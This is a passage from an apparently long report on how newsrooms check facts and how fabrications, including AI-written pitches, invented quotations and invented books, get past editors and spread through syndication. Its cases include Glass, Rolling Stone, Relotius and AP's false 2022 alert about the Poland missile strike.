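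Waugh's evidence does not show that the outlets copied one another. They may have drawn on Qwoted separately. The number of appearances may also overstate how many editors made a decision. Yahoo's article about a "15-minute sunlight rule", for example, seems to be a reprint of the one in Tom's Guide. Of the four ways of failing, everyone trusting the same earlier publication is the hardest to document, because proving it requires knowing why each journalist believed the expert, and journalists rarely explain this in print.

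A writer's earlier publications can mislead commissioning editors too. Editors at the science magazine Undark received an elaborate AI-written pitch about American recruits in the Vietnam War. They kept asking to talk with the writer, and when they finally did so by phone, the writer clearly did not know the material in the pitch. Other outlets had already published this writer. An editor who accepted those articles as a credential would have been relying on checks that the outlets may never have done.

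### What caught the errors

The most surprising detections came at the payment stage. Blanchard could not give Wired the details its payment system required, and asked for PayPal or a cheque instead. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (2026) reports that Kevin Edwards, an editor in Mississippi, grew suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name from the byline. He then found that the writer's social media links were dead or had never existed.

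Payment works as a check because, unlike the editing in these cases, it compares the writer's claim with something outside the text, is somebody's job, and doesn't go through until the details match. The two AI detectors that Wired's editor used examined only the text, and both classified the story as probably human. Still, an invoice can expose only a false identity, usually after publication. Marco Buscaglia, who supplied the summer reading list, worked under his own name, so his paperwork would have raised no questions.

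Readers found errors by checking things the publication could have checked first. A reader called Iris searched Poilievre's March speeches, failed to find the quotation, and asked the reporter about it on Bluesky the day after publication. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later, and explained that its reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

People who have been misquoted are even better placed to notice errors, since they know what they said. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published false quotations, and the man it attributed them to noticed. The site dismissed the reporter, which a commenter quoted by Tsai called a distraction from the loss of fact-checkers and copy editors over the past decade. The commenter has a point, but Rosenbaum's book had plenty of editors, so restoring jobs would help only if the work included checking quotations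 against their sources. Publishers also can't count on complaints. Swisher and Barrett commented on the quotations in Rosenbaum's book when the Times contacted them, and an expert who doesn't exist can't complain.

Some editors caught fabrications before publication. Blanchard pitched Jacob Furedi, editor of the newsletter Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained to study deaths. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* reports that Furedi looked for more details and found that the town did not exist. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that in Toronto, Nicholas Hune-Brown of the online magazine The Local followed up a suspicious pitch and uncovered a freelancer who had placed fake stories with major newsrooms.

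These editors' discoveries did not always reach others in time. Edwards learned too late that another editor had already seen through the same writer. Editors at several science magazines separately warned the real Caroline Williams about suspicious emails, and Science learned of the problem only when one of its editors saw her public appeals on LinkedIn.

### Why a list of incidents cannot give an error rate

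These cases became public because somebody noticed a problem and somebody else reported it. Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes in journalism also depends on people noticing and reporting errors. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, calls it a round-up of the main examples and asks readers to send in any it has missed.

The number of known cases depends on how many fabrications get published, what share of them anyone notices, and what share of those become news. If one published fabrication in ten becomes news, a list of 30 cases implies about 300 fabrications; if one in a thousand does, it implies about 30,000. Nothing in the list shows which estimate is closer. A longer list next year could mean that more fabrications are being published, or only that more people are looking for them.

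Rosenbaum's book shows how much the number of errors found depends on how thoroughly people check. The Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, and Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful". The known total later reached 26, although the published text had not changed.

Public cases are also unusual. A false quotation is more newsworthy in a book about truth than in most other books, and an error in The New York Times has far more readers who might spot it. The list leaves out most of the occasions when checking worked, because a rejected pitch rarely makes the news. This helps explain why ordinary editing failed in nearly every published case.

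An error rate is the number of errors divided by total output, and AI is increasing that output. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Waugh puts the writer's total output at around 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources. These articles are relevant even if nobody has found a false statement in them. Routine output like this attracts few careful readers, so any errors would be less likely to reach a list of known errors.

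No study seems to have directly measured what share of published AI-assisted articles contain a fabrication, but some have measured parts of the problem. Russell and colleagues surveyed American newspapers and classified about 9% of new articles as at least partly AI-generated. This indicates how common the practice is, but not how many articles are wrong. For a 2026 study in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues audited the references of about 2.5 million published biomedical papers. Because those papers had already passed editors and reviewers, this kind of audit can give a rate of invented references in published work, though only for one field. It does not cover invented quotations or experts.

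For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier sent local stories from 14 American newspapers to people named in them as sources and asked them to identify mistakes. The sources reported at least one mistake in 61% of the stories. This figure can't be used as a rate of AI fabrication, because the survey was done long before chatbots and some of the complaints were about emphasis or missing context. But Maier chose the stories without waiting for anyone to complain, so he could calculate a rate.

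## How did newsrooms divide the work of checking before AI?

Before chatbots, newsrooms had two main ways of dividing the work of checking. Some magazines gave it to a separate fact-checker, who went over every claim after the writer had finished. Newspapers left it to the reporter and relied on editors to ask questions. Under both arrangements someone was responsible for checking, which was not the case with the Sun-Times supplement. But The New Republic, Rolling Stone and Der Spiegel all had fact-checkers and still published stories that were discredited once someone looked for independent evidence.

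### The magazine model and the newspaper model

Time, founded in 1923, had researchers who checked the smallest details in its articles, and Columbia Journalism Review credits their system with setting the standard for American magazines. The New Yorker adopted rigorous checking after it ran an error-filled profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay in 1927. In an article quoted in beSpacific's *What's a Fact Anyway*, the magazine's Fergus McIntosh writes that its checking department has nearly 30 people and that "it is labor, at scale, that produces accuracy."

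*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018), a study for the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, describes two models of checking. In the magazine model, a checker who had no part in reporting or shaping the story compares each claim, line by line, with the writer's source material. In the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for the facts. Editors question doubtful claims and look for gaps in the sourcing. Copy editors may confirm names, dates and figures against written sources, but they don't usually phone the people in the story.

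Many editors who used the newspaper model told Borel that they relied on a "sniff test" or "gut check" and looked up only what sounded wrong to them. This kind of plausibility reading makes sense only if the reporter has already verified the material. A reporter who attended the meeting and took notes has usually done much of that verification. If the reporter got the material from a chatbot and didn't check it, the only check left is the editor's sense of what sounds wrong.

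### A magazine check, step by step

The check begins with an annotated draft. The guidelines that Borel collected from 29 outlets generally require writers to mark the source of each fact and hand over documents, contact details and interview transcripts. If a writer had really interviewed Piet Maes, the made-up historian who recommended Joan Tarrant's *The Herring Clerks*, the note in the margin might read "phone interview, recording at 12 minutes", with his phone number beside it.

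The checker then marks everything that could be wrong. *Vaunted* (Helfand, 2025) describes how The New Yorker does this. New checkers print out the proofs and underline all the facts, which puts lines under almost every word, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Note (2025-09-30 22:42)* (2025). In the sentence about Maes, a checker would underline the historian's name and profession, the book's title, author and date, and every word of the quotation.

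Next, the checker compares the underlined words with the evidence. Borel found that some outlets want checkers to use the sources the writer provided, while others like them to do original reporting. *The New Yorker* warns new checkers not to trust books, which tend not to be fact-checked, though their endnotes are "a gold mine", according to another passage from Helfand's article in beSpacific's *The History of The New Yorker’s Vaunted Fact-Checking Department*. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* bears out the warning.

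Then the checker phones people. Some outlets let checkers read a quotation back word for word, while others could fire a checker for doing so, presumably because sources may try to take back what they said. A checker who can't read out the quotation can still check its substance, for example by asking Maes whether the book was as gripping as a thriller. Helfand finds a source who disputes things more helpful than one who doesn't. The checker should also find out whether anyone the story shows in a bad light has had a chance to respond.

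Someone has to settle the disagreements that arise during checking. *'We Stand Corrected'*, a scholarly chapter on The New Yorker, describes checkers as mediators between the writer, the editor, the copy editor and the lawyers. As mediators, they don't have the last word, and many are junior to the people whose work they question.

A later edit can also undo a check. When a Time checker asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what kind of dog he had, Drucker described his lame, half-blind beagle as a "hunting dog". The checker recorded the answer correctly, but the writer changed it to "ferocious German Shepherd", and the false description was published.

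Discover magazine aimed to spend three to four hours checking a 235-word item and up to 25 hours checking a 3,100-word feature. At the average pay Borel reports, about $28 to $34 an hour, 25 hours of checking would cost roughly $700 to $860. One editor told Borel that everybody at the publication agreed a full-time checker would greatly improve it, but the company wanted to see more clearly how the job would make money.

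### How many newsrooms employ checkers?

In October 2017 Deborah Blum, who directs the Knight programme, asked 25 science editors at a workshop whether they regularly worked with fact-checkers. Only about six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018). Blum knew of no data on the question, so she hired Borel to collect some. Editors at 79 outlets that cover science answered the survey, and said who was responsible for checking facts:

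| Who checks | Share of outlets |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers or researchers | 34% |
| Writers | 20% |
| Editors | 18% |
| Copy editors | 15% |
| Writers and editors together | 9% |
| Other | 4% |

About two thirds of outlets said they had formal fact-checking, with hardly any difference between print and digital publications. Since only 34% gave the work to designated checkers, "formal" evidently includes a lot of checking by people who also wrote or edited the story. Among outlets that did use checkers, 61% gave them no written guidelines and 57% did not train them. Borel points out that some may hire people who are already experienced.

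The true share of outlets with checkers may be lower than 34%. Borel's team had a list of 247 outlets, and those that take pride in their checking were perhaps more likely to reply. The survey also covered only science journalism, left out wire services, and is now more than eight years old.

The interviews revealed a third arrangement, which Borel calls the hybrid model. An outlet gives long or legally risky features a full check and treats shorter items as a newspaper would. In 2018, Wired used the magazine model in print and the hybrid model on its website. The hybrid model can be a reasonable way to spend a small budget, but somebody has to decide which stories get the full check. Wired didn't properly fact-check its article by the fictional "Margaux Blanchard", although it would normally have expected a proper check for a newcomer. Undark, another hybrid outlet, considers a writer's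 experience and whether it has worked with them before.

### The New Republic: the writer supplied the notes

Stephen Glass wrote for The New Republic, a political magazine in Washington, until its editor, Charles Lane, fired him in May 1998. He had made up people, companies and events. The magazine concluded that 27 of his 41 articles for it contained invented material.

The New Republic had fact-checkers, and Stephen Glass had worked as one himself. When a scene had left no public record, the checkers compared the article with the reporter's notes. Glass forged notes to match the scenes he invented, so a more careful comparison would only have confirmed that the two agreed.

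Glass's last story, "Hack Heaven", was about a teenage hacker who extorted a job from a software company called Jukt Micronics. Adam Penenberg, a reporter for Forbes's website, tried to follow up the story but found no trace of the company. Glass then produced a crude company website and a telephone number with a voicemail greeting. A checker who used the contact details in Glass's notes might have reached something that seemed to confirm the story. But Glass could not control business registers or what people at other software companies remembered, and these exposed the fabrication.

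The value of a piece of evidence depends on whether the writer could have produced it. Annotating a draft makes honest mistakes much easier to find, because an honest writer's notes contain the right answer, but a dishonest writer can use the annotations to control where the checker looks.

### Rolling Stone: each person trusted someone else's judgment

On 19 November 2014, Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which Sabrina Rubin Erdely described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, as told by a student called "Jackie". The magazine effectively retracted the account on 5 December. The police later found no substantive basis for it, though nobody at the magazine had forged anything.

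Rolling Stone asked Columbia Journalism School to investigate. The publisher, Jann Wenner, hoped the inquiry would "somewhat exonerate us", one of its authors recalls in Columbia Journalism Review, but it did not. The magazine gave the investigators Erdely's records and drafts and agreed to publish their report unedited, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. The report, Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone’s investigation*, finds failures in reporting, editing, supervision and fact-checking, and rules out a lack of resources as the cause.

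Most importantly, nobody had spoken to three friends who met Jackie on the night in question. The story quoted them unflatteringly, using only words supplied by Jackie. All three later said they would have talked to Erdely and denied saying those words. The inquiry concludes that calling them would almost certainly have changed the editors' plans.

The checker questioned a passage in the draft that quoted one of the friends, Ryan, refusing to take part in the article. Beside it she wrote, "Put this on Jackie?" and "Any way we can confirm with him?" She raised the point with Erdely and with Sean Woods, the story's editor. Erdely and Woods decided they were comfortable leaving readers with the impression that the magazine had contacted Ryan, and the checker didn't take it further. Coco McPherson, who headed the checking department, read the final draft and saw no need to raise anything. When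 the investigators asked her about the three friends, McPherson answered that editors "above my pay grade" had made those decisions.

Will Dana, the managing editor, had read drafts with these gaps. He told the investigators he "had a faith" that the fact-checking would sort them out, but the head of checking regarded the problem as one for the editors to decide. Erdely was surprised that no one asked why she hadn't called the friends, and she "wasn't going to press that issue". This is closer to diffusion of responsibility than anything in the Sun-Times case, because several people knew of the gap or could see it in the drafts, and each could leave it to a colleague. But their accounts conflict. Woods remembers asking Erdely repeatedly to reach the friends, and the records don't settle who is right.

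The checker had also talked to Jackie for more than four hours, and had no doubts afterward because Jackie had corrected details instead of just agreeing. Helfand's advice about disputatious sources doesn't help here, because Jackie's corrections could bring the draft closer to her own account but could not show whether that account was true.

Other apparent support also came from Jackie. Erdely felt that Jackie had a "stamp of credibility" because a university employee had introduced them, and the checker thought the university believed the story. The university had reached no conclusion. The employee and the student activists knew what Jackie had told them, and the university had heard a different, less detailed version from her. The fraternity had its own records. After publication, it reported finding no sign of a party on the night in question and no member who had worked as a lifeguard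 at the university pool, as Jackie said her attacker had. But Erdely had asked the fraternity only for comment on unspecified allegations, and the checker had relied on that exchange.

The senior editors told the investigators that they saw no need to change their procedures. They had a point, because the existing procedure did produce the right question. But the checker lacked the authority to insist on an answer, and according to the inquiry, checkers must be able to challenge people much more senior than they are.

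### Der Spiegel: one and a half checkers where fifty seemed to be at work

The German news magazine Der Spiegel had a checking department, the Dokumentation, that was far larger than any other German publication's. About 50 of its roughly 80 employees verified articles. Even so, Claas Relotius passed off invented scenes and people as real for years. He wrote or contributed to roughly 60 articles for the magazine and its website from 2014 and won about 40 prizes. The magazine disclosed the fraud in December 2018. A three-person commission, including two people who held senior posts at the magazine, published its findings the following May in *Der Fall Relotius* (Der Spiegel, 2019).

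Despite the department's size, from 2001 the Gesellschaft section, where Relotius wrote long narrative features, had only one checker of its own and a half-time colleague. They handled stories from any country and on any subject. The department's other checkers worked in teams of specialists, but the section's checker seldom consulted them. Colleagues noticed that his manuscripts were unusually "white", meaning that he had corrected very little. When the department rechecked Relotius's articles, it found glaring mistakes that he had missed.

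So ordinary carelessness is part of the explanation. For this kind of writing, the rules also required less effort to verify descriptions of places and social settings. Relotius exploited this by asking the checkers to look again at some minor point and telling them not to bother with another because he had it from the local police. If a claim was contradictory or impossible to verify, he often said he had seen it himself or had read the files on the spot.

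On 14 November 2018 Juan Moreno, a freelancer who was writing a story with Relotius about the Mexican border, emailed the checker evidence that Relotius's half was wrong. The next day the checker told him that he was responsible only for normal verification, and otherwise had to believe the author. The story came out a day later. The checker's reply sounds feeble, but it describes the arrangement accurately. He could check the height of a mountain, but if the only evidence for a conversation was that the reporter had been there, all he could do was ask the reporter. (Moreno had asked him to keep the email confidential, which can't have helped.)

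Outside the department, colleagues treated its approval as proof. In 2017 a crew from Spiegel TV, the magazine's television company, found a boy whom Relotius had written about in Iraq, and several facts didn't match the article. The crew accepted Relotius's explanations and didn't feel responsible for investigating further, partly because they assumed that the Dokumentation had checked the story. Something similar may have happened on the jury of a major journalism prize. One juror, the editor of a rival magazine, recalled that when colleagues wondered whether a Relotius story could be true, Der Spiegel's editor replied that the Dokumentation had checked it. Der Spiegel's editor denied that the jury had discussed whether the stories were true, and the juror then qualified his account.

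Two weeks after Moreno's warning, Der Spiegel printed a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius from the Pacific islands of Kiribati, where he had never been. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to join the magazine's chief editors, knew about the accusations and the passages. He told the commission he had assumed somebody would talk to the checker.

The magazine's managers also let Relotius supply the evidence for his own defence. They gave him Moreno's questions, and he answered with more lies and forged emails. One forged email, supposedly from a militia member's wife, weakened Fichtner's trust in videos in which two militia members said they had never met Relotius. Moreno had driven about 700 kilometres across the American desert to find the first of them. The company exposed the forgery when it opened Relotius's work account and found the original email.

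One of the commission's remedies was a weekly random draw to pick one story for an extended check, in which the author had to hand over notes, recordings and the phone numbers of people in the story. A second draw would pick a story to go unchecked, so that every author had to work as if no one would check their story. People had repeatedly told the commission that the checking department made writers lazy, and one checker said that two or three of them would have no chance in the job market without it. The second draw is an odd remedy because it would let some errors through on purpose. Whether it would prevent more errors than it let through depends on how much less care writers take when they expect a check. Experiments on shared checking are a better guide to that than one magazine's scandal.

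### The errors that readers never saw

Defenders of fact-checking can reply that these scandals are famous because they are rare, and that nobody hears about the mistakes checkers remove. Helfand writes that his article about The New Yorker's checkers had 79 errors when he handed it in, and that a checker fixed them over perhaps a dozen hours on the phone. He repeats a story that a checker in the 1980s found a thousand errors in one unedited issue, but adds that this figure would fail a fact-check.

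Der Spiegel has a better-documented number. Digiday, citing Hauke Janssen, head of the magazine's fact-checking department (the Dokumentation), reports that a 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue. Some may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how many of the errors would have misled readers. But if only one in a hundred was serious, that would be about 11 a week, or nearly 600 a year.

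I find no reason in the scandals to doubt this.

The checkers were good at finding honest mistakes, but they failed when the only evidence came from the person they were checking. We can't tell from the correction counts how many of those mistakes the writers would have found themselves if they had known that no checker would review their work.

### What changes when a model writes the draft

Magazine fact-checking depends on the writer knowing where each fact came from. A language model can list sources under its draft, but the same process produces both the list and the draft, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Glass's notes had the same problem, although a model's list can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive.

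Checking AI output is in one way easier than checking stories was at The New Republic. Glass built a website to protect his story, and Relotius forged emails. Nobody usually defends an invented book in a chatbot's reading list, so searching a library catalogue will probably expose it. Some AI tools also link to real material, as one did with the video of Pierre Poilievre's speech.

If a draft doesn't link its claims to sources, somebody has to find a source for every claim from scratch, which is closer to reporting than to checking. The hours budgeted for checking annotated drafts will then be too few. The time saved in writing may become extra work for the checker, or that work may not get done if the publisher doesn't allow more hours. Der Spiegel's commission wanted the Dokumentation to stop checking drafts that arrived without marked sources. Under that rule, Marco Buscaglia would have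 had to look for a source for each of the fifteen books on the summer reading list, and he would have found none for ten of them.

The checker at Der Spiegel trusted the author about things that only the author could have seen. A model's draft has no such author. If the draft includes a detail about Maes laughing while recommending the book, and the contractor has never spoken to Maes, no one involved in writing it saw that happen.

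## What happens to an error once a story is syndicated?

Fact-checkers at magazines such as The New Yorker and Der Spiegel each check stories for one publication. A news agency such as the Associated Press (AP) or Reuters sells the same story to many publishers, which often run it without checking it again. If the agency's editors miss an error, it can appear on many websites within minutes. The agency can correct its own copy, but it mostly has to ask the publishers to correct theirs.

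### How agency copy arrives, and why editors trust it

An agency sends each story to its customers' editing systems as text with labelled fields attached. Many agencies use NewsML-G2, a format from the standards body IPTC. According to IPTC's *Receiving NewsML-G2*, the fields include the byline, subject, urgency, usage rights and publication status. If the agency leaves the status out, the receiving system should treat the story as "usable". The customer therefore learns that it may publish the story, but none of the basic fields lists which claims the agency checked. Some websites post agency stories automatically.

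Trusting the agency is usually sensible. It has its own reporters and editors, and a small newspaper would gain little by subscribing if it had to re-report every story. In many US states, the law also protects publishers who reprint a reputable agency's story if they had no reason to doubt it.

Some newsrooms have written this trust into their rules. In the 2000s the BBC told staff on its news website to use a report from a single agency only with great care and clear attribution. But an AP report on a White House statement could stand alone, just as a BBC correspondent's report could. Another BBC guide allowed a single source for breaking news if the story named the source, which "reportedly" did not do, and made clear that the news was unconfirmed. Under the BBC's later Editorial Guidelines, staff should normally rely on an agency report only if a BBC correspondent can substantiate it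 or it comes from a reputable national or international agency.

According to its *Standards & Values*, Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and such stories need special authorisation. This means an editor judges the person behind the claim, rather than the agency as under the BBC's rule. An agency's customers usually can't judge that person themselves, because the agency doesn't tell them who its anonymous sources are.

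*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a 2008 Cardiff University study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how much British news came from agencies, though it is now old. It examined domestic news from two weeks in spring 2006, covering 2,207 stories from the Guardian, the Independent, The Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 items from BBC and ITV programmes. For each one, it looked for earlier agency copy, coverage in other media and press releases with the same content.

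| Use of agency copy or other media | Newspaper stories | Broadcast items |
|---|---|---|
| All of the story | 30% | 16% |
| Most of it | 19% | 11% |
| Mixed with other information | 13% | 20% |
| A little | 8% | 18% |
| Agency covered the story, but its copy was not used | 5% | 5% |
| No evidence of agency copy | 25% | 30% |

The first two rows add up to 49% of newspaper stories, although the figure in the study's summary is 47%. Readers could hardly have known how many stories relied on agencies, because the newspapers credited an agency for only 1% of stories and put a named journalist's byline on 72%.

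Lewis and colleagues also traced 19% of newspaper stories wholly or mainly to public relations material, some of it received through agencies. Reporters at the Press Association, Britain's main domestic agency, described writing up to ten stories a day. So a newspaper that trusted the agency's checks may sometimes have printed a press release that neither the newspaper nor the agency had checked.

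Only half the newspaper stories showed any attempt to verify their main source or put it in context, and fewer than one in five did so in a meaningful way. Press Gazette printed a reply, apparently from the Daily Mail, to similar criticism. It said the paper spent "time and talent" on checking and expanding agency reports. The Cardiff figures don't rule this out, because a journalist who phones a source and finds that the agency was right may have no reason to change the story, and the check then wouldn't show in the article.

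### Nine minutes at the Associated Press

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine's power grid, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate Russian attack there could have drawn the alliance into the war.

At 1:32 p.m. Eastern time, James LaPorta, a national security reporter at AP, wrote in an internal Slack channel that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. He attributed this to a senior US intelligence official and added "vetted by Ron Nixon", referring to an AP vice president in charge of investigations. AP requires reporters who want to use an anonymous source to tell a news manager who the source is and get approval, which the agency calls vetting. It also calls for a second source but allows exceptions case by case, according to its own report on the affair, *AP fires reporter,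 reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022).

Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* uses the Slack messages to reconstruct what followed. Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, immediately asked whether AP could send an alert or needed confirmation from another source. LaPorta answered, "That call is above my pay grade." (Rolling Stone's head of checking used the same phrase about the gaps in "A Rape on Campus".) Leff asked whether he could write a story, but he was at a doctor's appointment and had already passed on all he knew.

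According to a Washington Post report quoted in Hot Air's *Hmmm* (2022), one editor favoured an alert and wrote, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this." Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, made the decision, writing, "Yes should be ok I see source vetted by @rnixon" (quoted by Fox News, 2022). AP sent the alert at 1:41 p.m.

| Person | Part in the alert | What they apparently believed or knew |
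|---|---|---|
| LaPorta | Passed on the tip | That Nixon had vetted the source, and that editors would decide whether to publish |
| Leff | Asked about a second source | Was unsure whether one source was enough |
| Karam | Approved the alert | That Nixon had vetted the source |
| Nixon | None | Had approved the same source for earlier stories, but did not know about this tip |
| John Leicester, a reporter in Kyiv | His byline was on the story | Had nothing to do with the anonymous claim |

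"Vetted by Ron Nixon" could mean that Nixon had once approved this person as a source, or that he had approved using the person for this story. LaPorta's words were accurate in the first sense, but the editors took them in the second. As a verification record, the phrase named the checker but left out what he had checked and when. Nixon could have cleared this up, but nobody seems to have waited to hear from him.

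Proper vetting might not have prevented the error, though. Vetting establishes who the source is, and this source was apparently a real official. Semafor suggests the tip may have accurately reflected what senior officials thought in the first minutes after the explosion. NATO later concluded that Ukrainian air defences had probably fired the missile. AP needed evidence about the missile, which the second-source rule was designed to provide. Leff had raised that rule at once, but the discussion moved on to who had vetted the source.

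AP decided that LaPorta was primarily responsible and dismissed him the following Monday. A spokesperson implied that the dismissal did not rest on this story alone. AP also said it had taken other disciplinary action but gave no details. Its standards editor, John Daniszewski, reminded all staff of the rules and acknowledged that they can become "muddled" when a reporter puts anonymous information straight into a Slack channel. That confusion seems a better explanation for the error than one reporter's misconduct, since LaPorta left the decision to the editors and Karam relied on an approval that Nixon hadn't given.

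### The copies that stayed online

AP's alert went to thousands of news outlets, according to *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. AP updated the story several times that day. Shortly after midnight, more than ten hours after the alert, it warned newsrooms that three US officials had contradicted the original claim. It replaced the online story with a correction on Wednesday afternoon, too late for newspapers printed overnight.

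Some customers passed on the new information. Boston.com replaced the story with the Associated Press' *Correction* (2022). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) ran a rewritten AP story reporting that the new assessment contradicted an official's earlier statement.

Other copies were still uncorrected more than three years later:

- The website of KESQ, a California television station, had the Associated Press' *Russian missiles crossed into NATO member Poland, killing two, official reports* in February 2026.
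- In June 2026 the Irish site BreakingNews.ie had Leicester's *Russian missiles crossed into Poland, killing two*, so the false claim still stood under the name of a reporter who had no part in it.
- The Indian site LatestLY had the Associated Press' *US official* in January 2026, above a notice that staff of another agency, the Press Trust of India, had "verified and authored" it. The text credits AP throughout, so the notice is probably standard wording that the site adds to everything from that agency.

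Reuters had been more careful. In *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two*, Grant and Pitas (2022) attributed the claim to AP and added that Reuters could not immediately confirm it, much as the old BBC guide recommended. But the Washington Free Beacon still had their story in April 2026, without AP's correction. Free Malaysia Today's *Russian missiles hit Poland, killing 2, says US intelligence* (2022) had the same uncorrected text in February 2026. Readers could see from the attribution that the claim was unconfirmed, but those who find either copy later can't tell from it that AP has withdrawn the claim.

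These examples can't show what share of publishers acted on the correction, because a search for the false sentence finds only the pages that still contain it.

### What a recall can reach

Agencies have several kinds of notice for mistakes. The International Fact-Checking Network's page *Criteria 6.5* reproduces Reuters' policy. A *correction* replaces a story containing a substantive error and identifies the change. A *refile* fixes something minor, such as a typing error. A *withdrawal*, or *kill*, is for a story too flawed for a correction to fix. Each carries an *advisory* line explaining the reason.

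When Reuters kills a story, the system deletes it at once from desktop products such as Eikon, a data service for financial professionals. For websites, an editor has to email the online desk, which asks customers to remove it. IPTC's format is stricter in theory. When an agency changes a story's status to "canceled", recipients must delete every version from all their systems, including archives. IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2008), which defines the same status for an earlier format, tells publishers to withdraw or retract anything they have already published.

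To carry out the instruction, the receiving system uses the story's identifier in the feed to find the version it should delete. If an editor has pasted the text into a new article or combined it with a local reporter's work, the system may find nothing to delete, and a person has to search for it. A site that copied the story from one of the agency's customers may never receive the notice. Free Malaysia Today ran Reuters' account of AP's story. A cancellation from AP would identify only AP's story, so Reuters would have to issue its own notice.

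An error can also survive in saved copies, because search engines and web archives store pages and readers take screenshots. Nobody can delete a printed newspaper, so a correction in a later issue reaches only those who read it.

Even the agency's own website can keep showing a story after the agency withdraws it. In 2011 Reuters posted a notice withdrawing a column that had wrongly said News Corp. received billions in tax refunds, but the column stayed up for another couple of hours, Poynter (2011) reported. After Reuters removed it, links led to an error page, which didn't tell readers that the claim was wrong. Reuters then planned to put a notice at the top of withdrawn articles.

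A news agency may kill a story that it still considers accurate. In 2024 Reuters withdrew two stories about a doping dispute while standing by their accuracy, according to The Baron's *Reuters kills stories after reporter arranged press accreditation for anti-doping official* (2024). One of its journalists had helped an official of the World Anti-Doping Agency get into a golf tournament under Reuters' name, which could make the sourcing look biased. An editor who receives a kill therefore needs to know the reason before deciding what to tell readers.

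An example with invented numbers shows how these gaps add up. An agency sends a false story to 40 republishers and later kills it. If 70% of them delete their copies, 12 remain. Suppose other sites have made 20 second-hand copies, and only 10% of those sites hear about the kill and delete theirs. That leaves another 18, so 30 of the 60 copies are still online. If the agency persuaded 90% of its republishers to delete the story instead of 70%, 22 copies would still be online, 18 of them second-hand.

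Delay also reduces the number of readers a kill can protect. Suppose each of the 40 original copies would eventually have 1,000 readers, 800 of them before the kill. The 28 deletions then spare 28 × 200 = 5,600 of 40,000 readers, or 14%, even though 70% of the publishers did what the agency asked.

### How often corrections follow errors

Most errors never lead to a recall. Scott Maier, whose survey of newspaper sources found mistakes in 61% of stories, published a follow-up in 2007. He examined 1,220 stories in which sources had identified factual errors, drawn from ten American newspapers, and found that about 98% went uncorrected. Editors can't correct errors they don't know about, so this figure isn't the share of correction requests they refused.

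Research on scientific papers gives a better idea of what happens after a formal recall. When a journal *retracts* a paper, it tells readers to stop relying on it but usually leaves it online with a notice attached. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical articles cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, mentioned the retraction. Some authors who didn't mention it may have used a copy they had saved earlier or taken the reference from another paper's reference list.

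More recently, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in the BMJ that 847 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, had included retracted clinical trials in their calculations. When the researchers left out those trials, the combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of the calculations they could repeat, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Some of the reviews came out before the retractions, so their authors had done nothing wrong, but the reviews kept circulating with the error, like newspapers printed before AP's correction.

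Errors should be easier to correct in science than in syndicated news, because published papers usually have permanent identifiers and researchers can search public databases of retractions. A reprinted news story often has a new headline and web address, and sometimes doesn't credit the agency. News recalls may therefore work even less well than retractions, although people stop reading news stories much sooner.

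### When copies look like confirmation

A reader who doubts a story may search for it elsewhere and feel reassured to find it on several sites. How much this should reassure them depends on whether the reports are independent. If a claim starts with even odds of being true, and a source is four times as likely to report it when it is true as when it is false, one report raises the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, but three copies of one report leave them at 4 to 1.

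The Poland story shows how hard it can be to tell a repeated claim from independent reporting. STV News' *Russian missiles kill two in Poland* attributed the claim to a senior US intelligence official without mentioning AP. Someone who read both it and AP's story could easily have thought that each newsroom had spoken to an official. A later AP version, still online in November 2025 as WHYY's *Russian missiles cross into Poland during strike on Ukraine*, added that a second person had confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck Poland. That person may well have been independent, and was right if "Russian" meant Russian-made, but where a missile was made doesn't establish who fired it.

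An AI system that searches the web can make the same mistake if it judges a claim by how many pages repeat it, because every uncorrected copy would count in the claim's favour. An invented quotation in a lifestyle supplement is probably more dangerous than the Poland error, which many articles explain. The quotation may have many copies and no article explaining that it is false.

It is unclear how often AI systems count copies of a story as confirmation. A large 2025 study of AI assistants' answers about the news, summarised in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers. Developers have since released newer models. A user who can't see where a claim came from can't tell whether two reports share an origin, though the 31% figure doesn't measure false confirmation directly.

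A fact-checker can also mistake copies of an error for independent confirmation. If 40 newspapers had printed the made-up page on which the historian Piet Maes recommends *The Herring Clerks*, an editor who searched for the quotation would find it on 40 websites, but every copy would come from the contractor's draft.

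## What do law, contracts and newsroom rules say about who must check?

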